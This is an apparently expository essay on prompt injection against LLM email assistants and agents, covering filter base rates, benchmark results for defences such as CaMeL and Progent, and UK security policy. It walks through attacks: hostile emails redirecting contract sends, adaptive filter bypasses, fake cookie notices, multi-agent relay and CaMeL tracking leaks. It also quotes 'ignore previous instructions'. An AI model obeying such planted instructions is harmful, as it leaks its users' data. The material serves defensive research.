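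### Filters and base rates

A detection filter, usually a small classifier trained on known injections, screens each email before the assistant's model reads it. Suppose the filter stops 99% of hostile emails and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, and a company receives 100,000 emails, of which 1,000 are hostile.

| | Hostile emails | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 99,000 |
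| Blocked | 990 | 990 |
| Delivered | 10 | 98,010 |

Ten hostile emails get through, and half of the blocked emails are harmless. If only 10 of the 100,000 emails were hostile, the filter would still block about 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99% of its alarms would be false. Making the filter less strict reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

The ten delivered emails succeed only if the model follows their instructions. If it followed one in twenty, the company could expect one successful attack for every 2,000 hostile emails. This assumes that the filter and the model fail independently, which is optimistic because an injection phrased as an ordinary business request may get past both. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security, since an attacker will look for the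 1% that works.

Tests with adaptive attacks support him. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences using AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which simulated agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. The attacks' success rates against three filters protecting an agent built on GPT-4o mini were as follows.

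| Filter | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and PIGuard did better with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where adaptive attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time. But on every model, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks with PIGuard or ProtectAI, because both removed text the agents needed.

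The filters did worst when the user let outside content determine the agent's actions, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. Adaptive attacks on such tasks got past PIGuard 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified the action in full. On an open-ended task, an attacker doesn't need to write anything that looks like a command. They can add an entry to the to-do list, for example, which gives a filter little to detect.

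In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

A filter is still worth having against criminals who send the same email to thousands of companies. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can always find another wording.

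### Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

David C advises developers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the email assistant's tools. Four measures limit that harm, and each can guarantee something about the assistant even if the model obeys every hostile email it reads.

| Measure | Example | What it guarantees | What a stranger could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
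| Least privilege | A request for a summary gives the assistant no sending tool | The assistant cannot send email during that task | Falsify the summary |
| Human confirmation | Software shows the recipient and the full message before sending | No email goes out unless the user approves it | Trick the user into approving |
| Isolation | The assistant's programs can connect only to the mail server | They cannot contact any other server | Misuse the mail server |
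| Restricted output | The model that reads new mail can return only one of eight folder names | An email can affect only where it is filed | Have an urgent email misfiled |

Under least privilege, a component gets only the access its task needs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends that agents also lose permissions when a task ends. An administrator can usually set an ordinary program's permissions once, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that an agent's tasks are not fixed, so the right permissions change with each request.

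One defence, Progent, derives a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request. In Ma and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 52.4% with no defence. With Progent, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by at most 7 percentage points. Limiting tools works less well when the user's task needs the same tool as the attack. For example, an assistant that has to send a contract needs the sending tool, and an attacker can try to change the recipient.

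David C suggests a simpler rule, which he credits to a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that had read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger was allowed to do, so it could not search the mailbox or send messages in the owner's name. The rule would stop the theft of the contract, but an assistant that followed it strictly could not answer many emails from new customers.

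Isolation, or sandboxing, confines an agent's programs to a restricted environment. Tallam and Miller note in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) that it does not prevent misuse of what the sandbox allows. For example, an agent that is allowed to send email can still email a secret. Preventing that requires information-flow control, in which software tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts where it may go.

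### CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", combines most of these measures. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison published in 2023. In this pattern, a privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model without tools reads that text instead.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues found a gap in this pattern in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). A hostile email can't make the privileged model call an extra tool, but it can make the quarantined model report a false address, so that the assistant sends the requested document to the wrong person. Their system, CaMeL, adds rules about how data may be used to close the gap.

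Suppose the mailbox owner asks the assistant, "Send the client our latest contract for Project A. Her address is in the emails about the project." A stranger has sent an email about Project A, telling the assistant to forward the last ten messages and saying that the client's address has changed.

1. The privileged model sees only the owner's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python, simplified here:

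```
emails   = search_mailbox("Project A")
contract = search_mailbox("latest Project A contract")
address  = quarantined_model("Find the client's address", emails, EmailAddress)
send_email(recipient=address, body=contract)
```

2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan line by line. It stores the search results and attaches tags, called capabilities, that record where each item came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the results.
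3. The quarantined model looks for the client's address in the emails. It may obey the instruction to forward ten messages, but it has no tool for doing so, and the plan has no such step. It may also believe the false address and return it.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted, because the quarantined model took it from emails that outsiders could write.
5. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks a policy, a short piece of code that allows or refuses a tool call. The policy might permit the email only if the recipient is already entitled to read the contract. The stranger is not, so the interpreter stops the message or asks the owner.

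The attack in which a stranger stole a contract while the owner asked for the status of Project A would fail earlier. The plan for that request would have steps to search, summarise and display the result, but none to send anything.

CaMeL therefore protects both the sequence of actions (control flow) and the values that pass through them (data flow). In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined how much each protection contributes by sorting 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a step that would never appear in the plan for the user's task, so planning before reading would normally defeat it without any data rules. In the other 47, the plan already contained what the attacker needed, so the data rules mattered.

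### CaMeL's results and its cost

Several groups re-ran CaMeL in 2026, usually to compare it with their own designs. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL on the full AgentDojo benchmark, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, which lets the agent decide each step as it goes, completed 59. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL was the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, but that it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models.

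Garby and colleagues measured the effect of the data rules separately by running 16 banking tasks three times each, with the rules off and then on.

| Model | Policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

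The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. Sixteen tasks are too few to estimate the drop precisely, though it was similar for both models.

Planning without seeing the data can prevent an agent from completing its task. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL with no policies lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. Most failures occurred because the agent had fixed its plan too early. If an ordinary agent searches for an invoice and finds a note that reads "see the attached spreadsheet", it can open the spreadsheet, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for it.

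The loss was smaller, 13.4 points, for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planners should reduce it further. They won't similarly reduce the losses caused by the policies, because a policy that forbids sending money to an account named in an email will block a legitimate payment however well the model plans.

### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

CaMeL does not check whether information is true. If a stranger emails that delivery has moved to Friday, the quarantined model may include this in a summary, and the user may act on it. Tallam and Miller add that a summary could pass a hidden instruction on to the user, who might follow it. They also note that CaMeL treats the user's request as fully trusted, so any hostile text the user pastes into it reaches the privileged model.

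Separating instructions from data doesn't help when the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in outside text. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill using the details in a file, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's designers consider this outside the threats it is meant to stop. A strict policy can block the attacker's payment, but it would also block the genuine one.

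An attacker can also influence which planned steps the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. Their plans included a step for closing cookie notices, since many websites show them. The researchers put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. In this attack, which they call branch steering, the attacker adds no new action but chooses where an expected click leads.

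Finally, CaMeL's tracking can have gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a plan that changes a variable only if a bank balance is above some amount. CaMeL tags the variable as secret if the plan changes it, but not otherwise. The unchanged variable still looks public, although it reveals that the balance was low. They found another leak in the code that lets CaMeL retry a failed plan. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal more. Ten such answers would be enough to identify a number between 0 and 1,023. The quarantined model cannot write these leaks into the plan, so an attacker would depend on the plan containing one by accident, but CaMeL's guarantee still depends on its interpreter having no such gaps.

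### Designs that build on CaMeL

CaMeL protects one agent at a time, and its protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to read a database and one to send messages. They planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address, and asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator included the planted instruction in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and added the email to its plan.

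Multi-CaMeL, a successor to CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and the data never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL, and in none with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced the share of work completed by a further 3.2 percentage points.

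Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole plan before any tool runs. CaMeL checks each tool call only when it reaches it, so it may do a lot of work before discovering that the last step is forbidden. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of every state it could pass through, and a program tests that map against rules such as this one:

AG( call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted) )

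AG means "in every state on every path". The rule forbids any plan that could send money when the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. If a plan breaks the rule, the program returns the offending path and the privileged model tries to rewrite the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the program sometimes rejects safe plans. The interpreter still has to check facts that only become known during the task, such as who may read a particular file.

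Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in a small programming language of their own, and produced computer-checked proofs that its tracking works. The agent practises its plan on an invented account before using the real one, so it can correct mistakes without reading hostile text. It can also approve particular uses of untrusted data, but only when it writes the plan. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both times when the task was to pay a bill according to a file. The proofs do not cover that case, because the plan had approved the use of the file.

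Screen-based agents are harder to isolate because they normally look at the screen before every click. Foerster and colleagues had the privileged model write a long plan with branches for what might appear on the screen. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without isolation, their system completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

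### The NCSC's advice and companies' practice

David C makes four kinds of recommendation. The first is awareness. Developers need to know about prompt injection, and the people responsible for a system's risks need to accept that no product will remove it. The second is secure design, in which safeguards outside the LLM limit what the system can do, as in CaMeL and the design patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. The third is making attacks harder, such as by marking untrusted text, though he tells readers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. The fourth is monitoring. Developers should log enough of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls to notice an attack. They should watch failed tool calls especially closely, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the early ones may show up in the log.

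The large AI companies follow the third recommendation, with examples including OpenAI's training and Microsoft's injection classifier for Copilot. They also use some of the design measures, such as the link filter that EchoLeak bypassed. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, can run commands in a sandbox and ask for approval.

AI companies have done less to limit what agents can do after reading untrusted text. OpenAI's consumer agents, Dots, are hard to reconcile with David C's rule about privileges unless the software removes a Dot's access to email and payment tools whenever it has read a stranger's text. Google DeepMind researchers helped to design CaMeL, and Microsoft has published a related system called Fides, but publication doesn't show that either company uses these designs in its products.

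Customers also cannot do all the monitoring themselves. In the ShadowLeak attack, for example, a company would have needed OpenAI's logs to see the request that carried its data out.

### Usefulness and approval

The main objection to strict isolation is that people want agents because agents can respond to what they find. An assistant that can't act on a customer's email saves little work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues openly accept this limitation, since their patterns are meant to stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Garby and colleagues cite another system that completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks with its data rules off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

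The objection is a strong argument against using one strict design for everything, but benchmark scores somewhat exaggerate the problem. They count a task as failed when a policy blocks a payment because the recipient came from an unknown web page, and many companies would want that payment blocked. The reduction in completed tasks also varies by system. Ma and colleagues found that it was at most 7 percentage points for Progent and ROPE, another system that tracks where data came from. A developer can use a flexible agent for low-risk work and reserve strict rules for payments and confidential files.

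Asking the user for approval can recover many of the lost tasks, but people who see frequent requests stop reading them. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 30 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The first malicious request will appear after about eleven months, on average, and by then the user will probably click "yes" out of habit. Willison notes that even careful people make such mistakes. Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged.

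Tallam and Miller propose asking the user for approval less often. Reading public information would need no approval, moving the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if untrusted data was involved, and sending email or money would need stronger checks. With CaMeL, a user could instead approve the whole written plan once, before the assistant reads anything hostile. That approval would cover the actions the assistant may take, but not the values it finds while carrying them out. The owner who approves sending a contract to the client doesn't yet know which address the quarantined model will return. Software could show her that address just before sending, with a warning that it came from a stranger's email and differs from the one in her contacts. She can judge that much more easily than she can answer a general question about whether to continue.

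## Whether LLMs need separate treatment, and what the UK government did

Permission checks, sandboxes and logs are all older than LLMs, and they are still the most dependable defences for the email assistant. This raises the question of whether LLM security needs separate treatment. Separate treatment could mean its own research, technical guidance or rules for companies, and an argument that justifies one may not justify the others.

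Parts of the British state have differed on whether to treat LLMs separately from other AI. The NCSC, a technical agency, and the AI Security Institute, a research body inside the government, have both published work specifically on LLMs. A House of Lords committee held an inquiry into them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which makes policy on AI, has mostly dealt with all AI together.

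| Date | Body | What it published | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | NCSC | Warnings about building products on LLMs | LLMs |
| November 2023 | NCSC and foreign partners | Guidelines for secure AI system development | All AI |
| February 2024 | House of Lords | Report of an inquiry | LLMs and generative AI |
| May 2024 | DSIT | Four studies and a draft code of practice | All AI |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Institute, as it was then called | Tests of five models | LLMs |
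| January 2025 | DSIT | Final Code of Practice | All AI |
| December 2025 | NCSC | Argument that prompt injection may never be fully fixed | LLMs |

### The NCSC's warnings and the Lords inquiry

David C warned companies about LLMs more than two years before his post on SQL injection. TechFinitive's *AI chatbots a security risk due to LLMs* quotes him as writing in 2023 that the models occupied "an interesting blind spot in our understanding". The NCSC's *Exercise caution building off LLMs* suggested that prompt injection might be inherent to the technology and said that nobody had a sure way to prevent it. Testers might need methods closer to social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates people, than to the usual tests for SQL injection. The agency advised organisations to design each application so that they could accept the worst outcome its permissions allowed.

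A companion post, the NCSC's *Thinking about security AI systems*, pointed out that LLMs were only one kind of machine learning and that the fundamentals of cyber security still applied to every kind. The two posts are compatible, because a system can have one new weakness and many old ones. That November the NCSC and its US counterpart, CISA, published guidelines covering all AI, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed.

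The House of Lords committee, by contrast, chose LLMs as its subject. The leading recommendations in its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), are mainly about economics and government. The committee told ministers to prepare for a turbulent period of international competition, to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy, and to guard against companies shaping regulation in their own favour. The inquiry shows that Parliament considered LLMs important enough to examine separately, but it is not evidence that their security is technically different.

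### The four studies of May 2024

On 15 May 2024 the UK government published *Research on the cyber security of AI* (2024), a set of reports to support its policy work. The same day, DSIT opened a public consultation on a draft code of practice. An annex to the consultation listed four commissioned studies.

| Study | Researchers | Evidence | Main numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University | Two literature reviews and seven interviews | 32 vulnerabilities and 22 example attacks |
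| Business survey | IFF Research | 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it | 47% had no security practices specific to AI |
| Review of recommendations | Peter Garraghan of Mindgard | 67 sources, nearly all from 2020 or later | 45 distinct recommendations |
| Review of research | Queen's University Belfast | About 18,000 publications, 415 of them analysed in full | Industry produced 28% of the 415 |

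In the survey, another 13% of businesses did not know whether they had AI-specific practices. 39% did not expect AI companies to build particular security features into their products, and 33% were unsure. DSIT concluded that businesses lacked knowledge, which is probably right. But the 47% may include businesses with good general security and no separate practices for AI, and some respondents said they did not use AI for anything sensitive. The survey covered only seven sectors, so its results do not represent British business as a whole.

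For Mindgard's *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations*, Garraghan searched academic work, company and government documents, news articles and technical blogs. He found 45 recommendations, though this count does not show how many of them worked. He sorted them into technical and general ones, and concluded that the risks strongly justified developing new recommendations.

The Belfast review is the study most likely to have missed LLM problems. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues did not include LLMs or prompt injection in their search terms, and they found that most academic work centred on image recognition. This was accurate, because researchers had spent years studying how to fool image classifiers. But prompt injection was only named in 2022, so a review of published papers was bound to contain little about it. The number of papers on a weakness depends more on how long researchers have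 studied it than on how dangerous it is.

### What the risk assessment counted

The risk assessment says the most about whether AI security is distinct. For DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), the researchers drew on 72 existing risk assessments and 28 publications from governments and industry, with a cut-off date of 10 February 2024. They labelled each vulnerability by its origin. If it arose only because of AI, they called it an AI vulnerability. If it would exist without AI, they called it a software vulnerability, and if either could produce it, they gave it both labels. Counting the labels in their tables gives these totals:

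| Phase of the system's life | AI only | Software only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Development | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Deployment | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Maintenance | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 11 | 6 | 15 | 32 |

About two-thirds of the vulnerabilities are therefore at least partly ordinary software security problems. But some of the labels are doubtful. The researchers put insider threats under AI alone, although a disloyal employee can sabotage any system. They also did not rank the vulnerabilities, because they thought any ranking would be subjective, so a missing log counts as much as a stolen model in the table.

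The list includes prompt injection, but under the misleading name "Inadequate input validation and sanitisation". That name appears twice, once for a software vulnerability that allows SQL injection and once for an AI vulnerability that lets an attacker insert commands into a model. A developer who read both entries might expect the same kind of fix to work for both. David C's 2025 post warned against this mistake.

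Five of the 22 example attacks involved language models, and three of those were prompt injections. One of the three targeted MathGPT, a public website that answered maths questions by having GPT-3 write a short program and then running it. In January 2023 a user got the model to write code that revealed the site's key for using GPT-3. He could have used the same method to crash the site or use up its budget. The developers changed the key and began filtering certain prompts. Most of the other 17 cases concerned facial recognition, malware detectors and similar systems.

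The interviews were a weak source of evidence about LLMs. The researchers invited 17 organisations and spoke to seven, including two academic experts. Only one of the five clients, a bank, reported using AI, but that count left out standard tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The other clients were most likely to encounter LLM risks through these tools, as EchoLeak later showed.

### Are the threats "broadly similar"?

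DSIT's first key finding from the research was that vulnerabilities and threats across AI technologies "are broadly similar to each other". It said the risk assessment had shown "significant commonalities" in the threats to all of them.

The published assessment offers little support for this. The researchers compared AI with ordinary software and compared the phases of a system's life, but they did not compare different kinds of AI. Each table combines the threats to chatbots and fraud detectors, so the tables cannot show whether the two face similar threats.

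The finding is still plausible for broad categories of attack. An attacker can poison the training data of almost any learned model, steal a copy of it, or craft an input that produces a wrong answer. The similarity is much weaker at the level of detail a developer needs. For example, a stranger's email that fools a spam filter puts an unwanted message in the inbox, while one that fools the email assistant may cause it to search the mailbox and send away a contract. Both attacks use crafted input, but defending against them requires different tests and different limits on what the system can do.

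### Whether DSIT commissioned a study of LLMs

None of the four studies was devoted to LLMs. DSIT did not mention such a study in the consultation or its later response, and gave no reason for not commissioning one.

Its later research followed the same pattern. For DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025), Perspective Economics identified companies that sell security services for software and AI. For *A study of cybersecurity literature on open source software and AI*, commissioned by the culture department (DCMS), researchers led by the University of Greenwich screened 14,561 academic records, found only 43 that met their criteria, and organised the review around open-source software.

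DSIT also asked Lancaster University to look for gaps in AI security research. According to Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research*, the team used automated methods to analyse more than 9,100 sources published since 2020. They found that researchers needed to do more on five subjects:

- how to verify the integrity of the data that AI systems use
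- the infrastructure beneath generative AI and agents
- risks to and from users, including reliance on false or malicious output
- where third-party models come from and how their developers trained them
- how to dispose of a model safely

Under infrastructure, the researchers asked how LLMs change what is needed to make a product secure by design. They also called agents an emerging threat with significant gaps in research. A review of all AI security thus identified LLM systems as one of the areas where knowledge was limited, which is some evidence that general research had not covered them well enough.

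The closest the government came to commissioning a study of LLMs was a contract from the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of DSIT. In a contract notice, AISI (2024) sought a partner to map the ways of attacking selected closed-source advanced AI systems, along with their safeguards. The systems were probably LLMs, since the Institute mainly evaluates general-purpose LLMs. It awarded the contract, worth £298,630, to Faculty Science Limited in October 2024. But the contract was meant to support the Institute's own threat models, and was separate from the studies behind the Code.

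Some possible reasons for DSIT's choice can be inferred from the record. DSIT based its code on the NCSC's guidelines, which already covered all AI, so broad studies fitted the policy it was preparing. It also wrote that it had coordinated with the parts of government working on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models), and it may have considered LLMs their responsibility. The "broadly similar" finding came out of the studies, so it cannot explain why DSIT originally chose them, but it may have made a later study of LLMs seem less necessary.

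### One code for all AI

DSIT explained in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* why it wanted a single code. It argued that much of an AI system's complexity lies outside the model, and that AI systems depend heavily on data. The first point holds for LLMs too, since faults outside the model contributed to both EchoLeak and the Cline incident.

DSIT weighed the code against regulation, certification, guidance for particular groups and an awareness campaign. Its published list of alternatives did not include a separate code for LLMs or for any other kind of AI.

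The consultation ran until 9 August 2024. Five days after it opened, *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to dangerous prompts, UK Government finds* (Villegas, 2024) reported the AI Safety Institute's results on jailbreaks. One part of DSIT was therefore publishing evidence on LLMs while another was consulting on AI in general.

DSIT received 123 responses, which it summarised in its *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025). Of the 116 people and organisations that answered the main question, 80% supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard, 11% opposed it and 9% did not know. Opponents who gave reasons often said that a new standard was unnecessary, or that the government should make the requirements compulsory straight away. A few respondents were confused by the number of cyber security codes DSIT was producing. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs,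 62% expected the code to have financial or other effects on them, though very few gave figures.

These doubts suggest that another code would meet some resistance, but they do not make a case for or against an LLM code, because DSIT did not ask about one. DSIT also asked whether it had missed any risks, such as those of frontier AI, and 46% of the 99 who answered said yes. It used the replies to rewrite the Code's introduction, emphasising what was distinct about AI security.

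DSIT published the final Code on 31 January 2025, according to its *AI cyber security* (2025). It had added one principle to the draft's 12, on transferring or retiring models and data. The department then took the Code to ETSI, a European standards organisation, which issued a technical specification based on it, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and later a European standard, EN 304 223.

Many respondents had asked for more practical detail, so DSIT commissioned the company Kainos to write an implementation guide. Mishcon de Reya's *A review of the UK Government AI security guidance* (2025) notes that the guide covers chatbots, fraud detection systems and LLM platforms. DSIT kept one set of principles for all AI and put advice for particular kinds of system in a separate document.

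### What the Code asks of an email assistant

The draft Code named LLMs in only one provision, which suggested teaching developers how to use them to make code more secure. Several other provisions did apply to the weaknesses of LLM applications, and DSIT changed some of these after the consultation. The Code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Problem | Draft of May 2024 | Final version of January 2025 |
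|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in retrieved content | Developers list possible attacks, which could include poisoned data later sent to the model | DSIT moved the list to the guide and expanded the general duty to model threats |
| An assistant with too much access | The system gets only the permissions it needs | DSIT kept this and clarified its scope |
| Harmful outputs | Components other than AI provide safeguards around outputs | DSIT rewrote this to focus on human oversight and added a duty to evaluate outputs |
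| Changes to a system prompt | Developers document their prompts | Developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts |
| Poisoned training data | Developers and data controllers check public training data, and data controllers should keep monitoring its sources | Developers document key facts about the training data |
| An attack in progress | Operators should log inputs and outputs | DSIT kept this and made the wording clearer |

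Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a law firm's summary of the final Code, gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples of attacks that threat modelling must address. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs. All three attacks have long been concerns for machine learning in general. Prompt injection is not among the examples, though proper threat modelling should include it.

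The change to the provision on outputs may have weakened the Code for LLM agents. DSIT's draft required non-AI safeguards around a model's outputs, which is close to what David C later recommended. CaMeL's interpreter is one such safeguard. Human oversight also helps, but is less dependable when requests for approval are frequent.

A developer could follow all of these provisions and still build an assistant from which a stranger can steal a contract. The assistant's job requires it to read messages from strangers and to send email, so it needs permission to do both. The Code's rule on permissions limits each kind of access separately, whereas the theft depends on having private data, hostile text and a way to send data out in the same task. The audit log would record changes to the system prompt, but this attack doesn't make any. The logs of inputs and outputs might reveal the theft afterwards.

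### OWASP's separate lists

Unlike DSIT, OWASP publishes separate lists of the ten main risks for machine learning and for LLM applications. The 2023 draft of the machine learning list and the 2025 edition of the LLM list overlap as follows.

| Subject | Machine learning list | LLM list |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile input | Input manipulation | Prompt injection |
| Poisoning | Data poisoning; model poisoning | Data and model poisoning |
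| Suppliers | AI supply chain attacks | Supply chain |
| Disclosure of data | Model inversion; membership inference | Sensitive information disclosure |
| Outputs | Output integrity attack | Improper output handling |
| Only on the machine learning list | Model theft; transfer learning attack; model skewing | |
| Only on the LLM list | | Excessive agency; system prompt leakage; vector and embedding weaknesses; misinformation; unbounded consumption |

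Half of the entries on the LLM list have rough counterparts on the other list, which supports DSIT's view that many threats are similar. But the counterparts are sometimes similar in name only. In an output integrity attack, someone alters a model's answer on its way to the person or program that uses it. Improper output handling means that an application passes the model's answer to other software without checking it. Protecting the answer in transit would not prevent the second problem.

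Most of the entries that appear only on the LLM list come from the application around the model. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. Vector and embedding weaknesses are flaws in the search step that retrieves documents. A fraud detector that only produces a score has no tools to misuse or system prompt to leak.

OWASP has since added a third list, for agents. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that each of these frameworks covers only part of the problem, since threats now range from harmful content and tampered models to several agents colluding. Cisco was promoting its own framework, but the argument is reasonable. A company that runs an LLM agent would have to consult at least two of OWASP's lists, and could still miss a risk that arises from how its systems interact.

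### The case for separate treatment

A complete argument for treating LLMs separately needs four premises:

1. LLMs have an important weakness that other software and other AI lack, or have in a much milder form.
2. The weakness can cause serious harm in systems that people use.
3. Developers who follow good general advice on AI security could still leave it unaddressed.
4. Separate treatment would help them more than adding material on LLMs to the general advice.

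Prompt injection is the best support for the first premise, because an attacker can use it to give the model a new task in ordinary language, which the model may then carry out with whatever tools it has. Fooling an image classifier only produces a wrong label from the set its developers defined.

Office software offers a partial precedent. Word-processing documents can contain macros, small programs that run when someone opens the file, and criminals have used them to spread viruses since the 1990s. As in prompt injection, a document that looked like data carried instructions. But a macro is a distinct part of the file, so the software can block it and still display the text. An email assistant cannot do the same, because the model has to interpret the stranger's words to summarise them. The first premise therefore holds for prompt injection, but not for everything that can go wrong with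 an LLM. Poisoning affects other models too, and a search that ignores an employee's permissions is a familiar mistake in access control.

Whether the second premise holds depends on what the LLM can do. Researchers have repeatedly stolen data from commercial assistants in demonstrations, and prompt injection was the most likely way into Cline. An attacker can gain much less from a chatbot with no tools and no private data. This suggests that special rules may be better applied to agents than to LLMs as a whole, which would also fit the Lancaster team's concern about agents and OWASP's decision to give them their own list.

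The email assistant example supports the third premise, since a developer could meet the Code's requirements without preventing the theft. The risk assessment shows how general advice can also mislead, because a developer who regards prompt injection as a failure to validate input may install a filter and consider the problem solved. But general measures such as least privilege, isolation and logging limit the damage even when a developer has never heard of prompt injection. The implementation guide also gives some advice specifically for developers of LLM systems. So the premise is true of the Code's principles, but less clearly so of the Code and the guide together.

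The fourth premise has the least evidence. None of DSIT's studies tested whether companies build safer products when they follow an LLM code than when they follow a general one. A separate code would also have drawbacks. An email service may use a conventional classifier to catch spam and an LLM to write summaries, so its developers would have to work out which code applied to which part. The boundary between the codes could become outdated quickly, since OWASP moved from LLMs to agents within a few years.

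DSIT's own approach nevertheless leaves room for such a code. It describes its codes as modular. All organisations should follow the one on cyber governance, those that make software should add the one on software, and those that work with AI should add the one on AI. The department wrote in the consultation that "the distinct security challenges presented by individual technologies need to be recognised and assessed". It used this kind of reasoning to justify a code for AI in addition to the one for software, although most of the vulnerabilities in its risk assessment were at least partly software problems. By the same reasoning, the overlap between LLMs and other AI does not on its own rule out a code for LLMs.

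Separate research is the easiest special treatment to justify. Experiments on image classifiers would not show how often an assistant obeys a hostile email, and the NCSC recognised in 2023 that testers would need new methods. Separate technical guidance is also justified, because developers need to know that a flaw that looks familiar can't be fixed in the usual way. The argument for a new code is weaker, because DSIT could address much of the gap by adding a few provisions to the existing one, such as a requirement that ordinary software restrict what an agent can do once it has read untrusted text.
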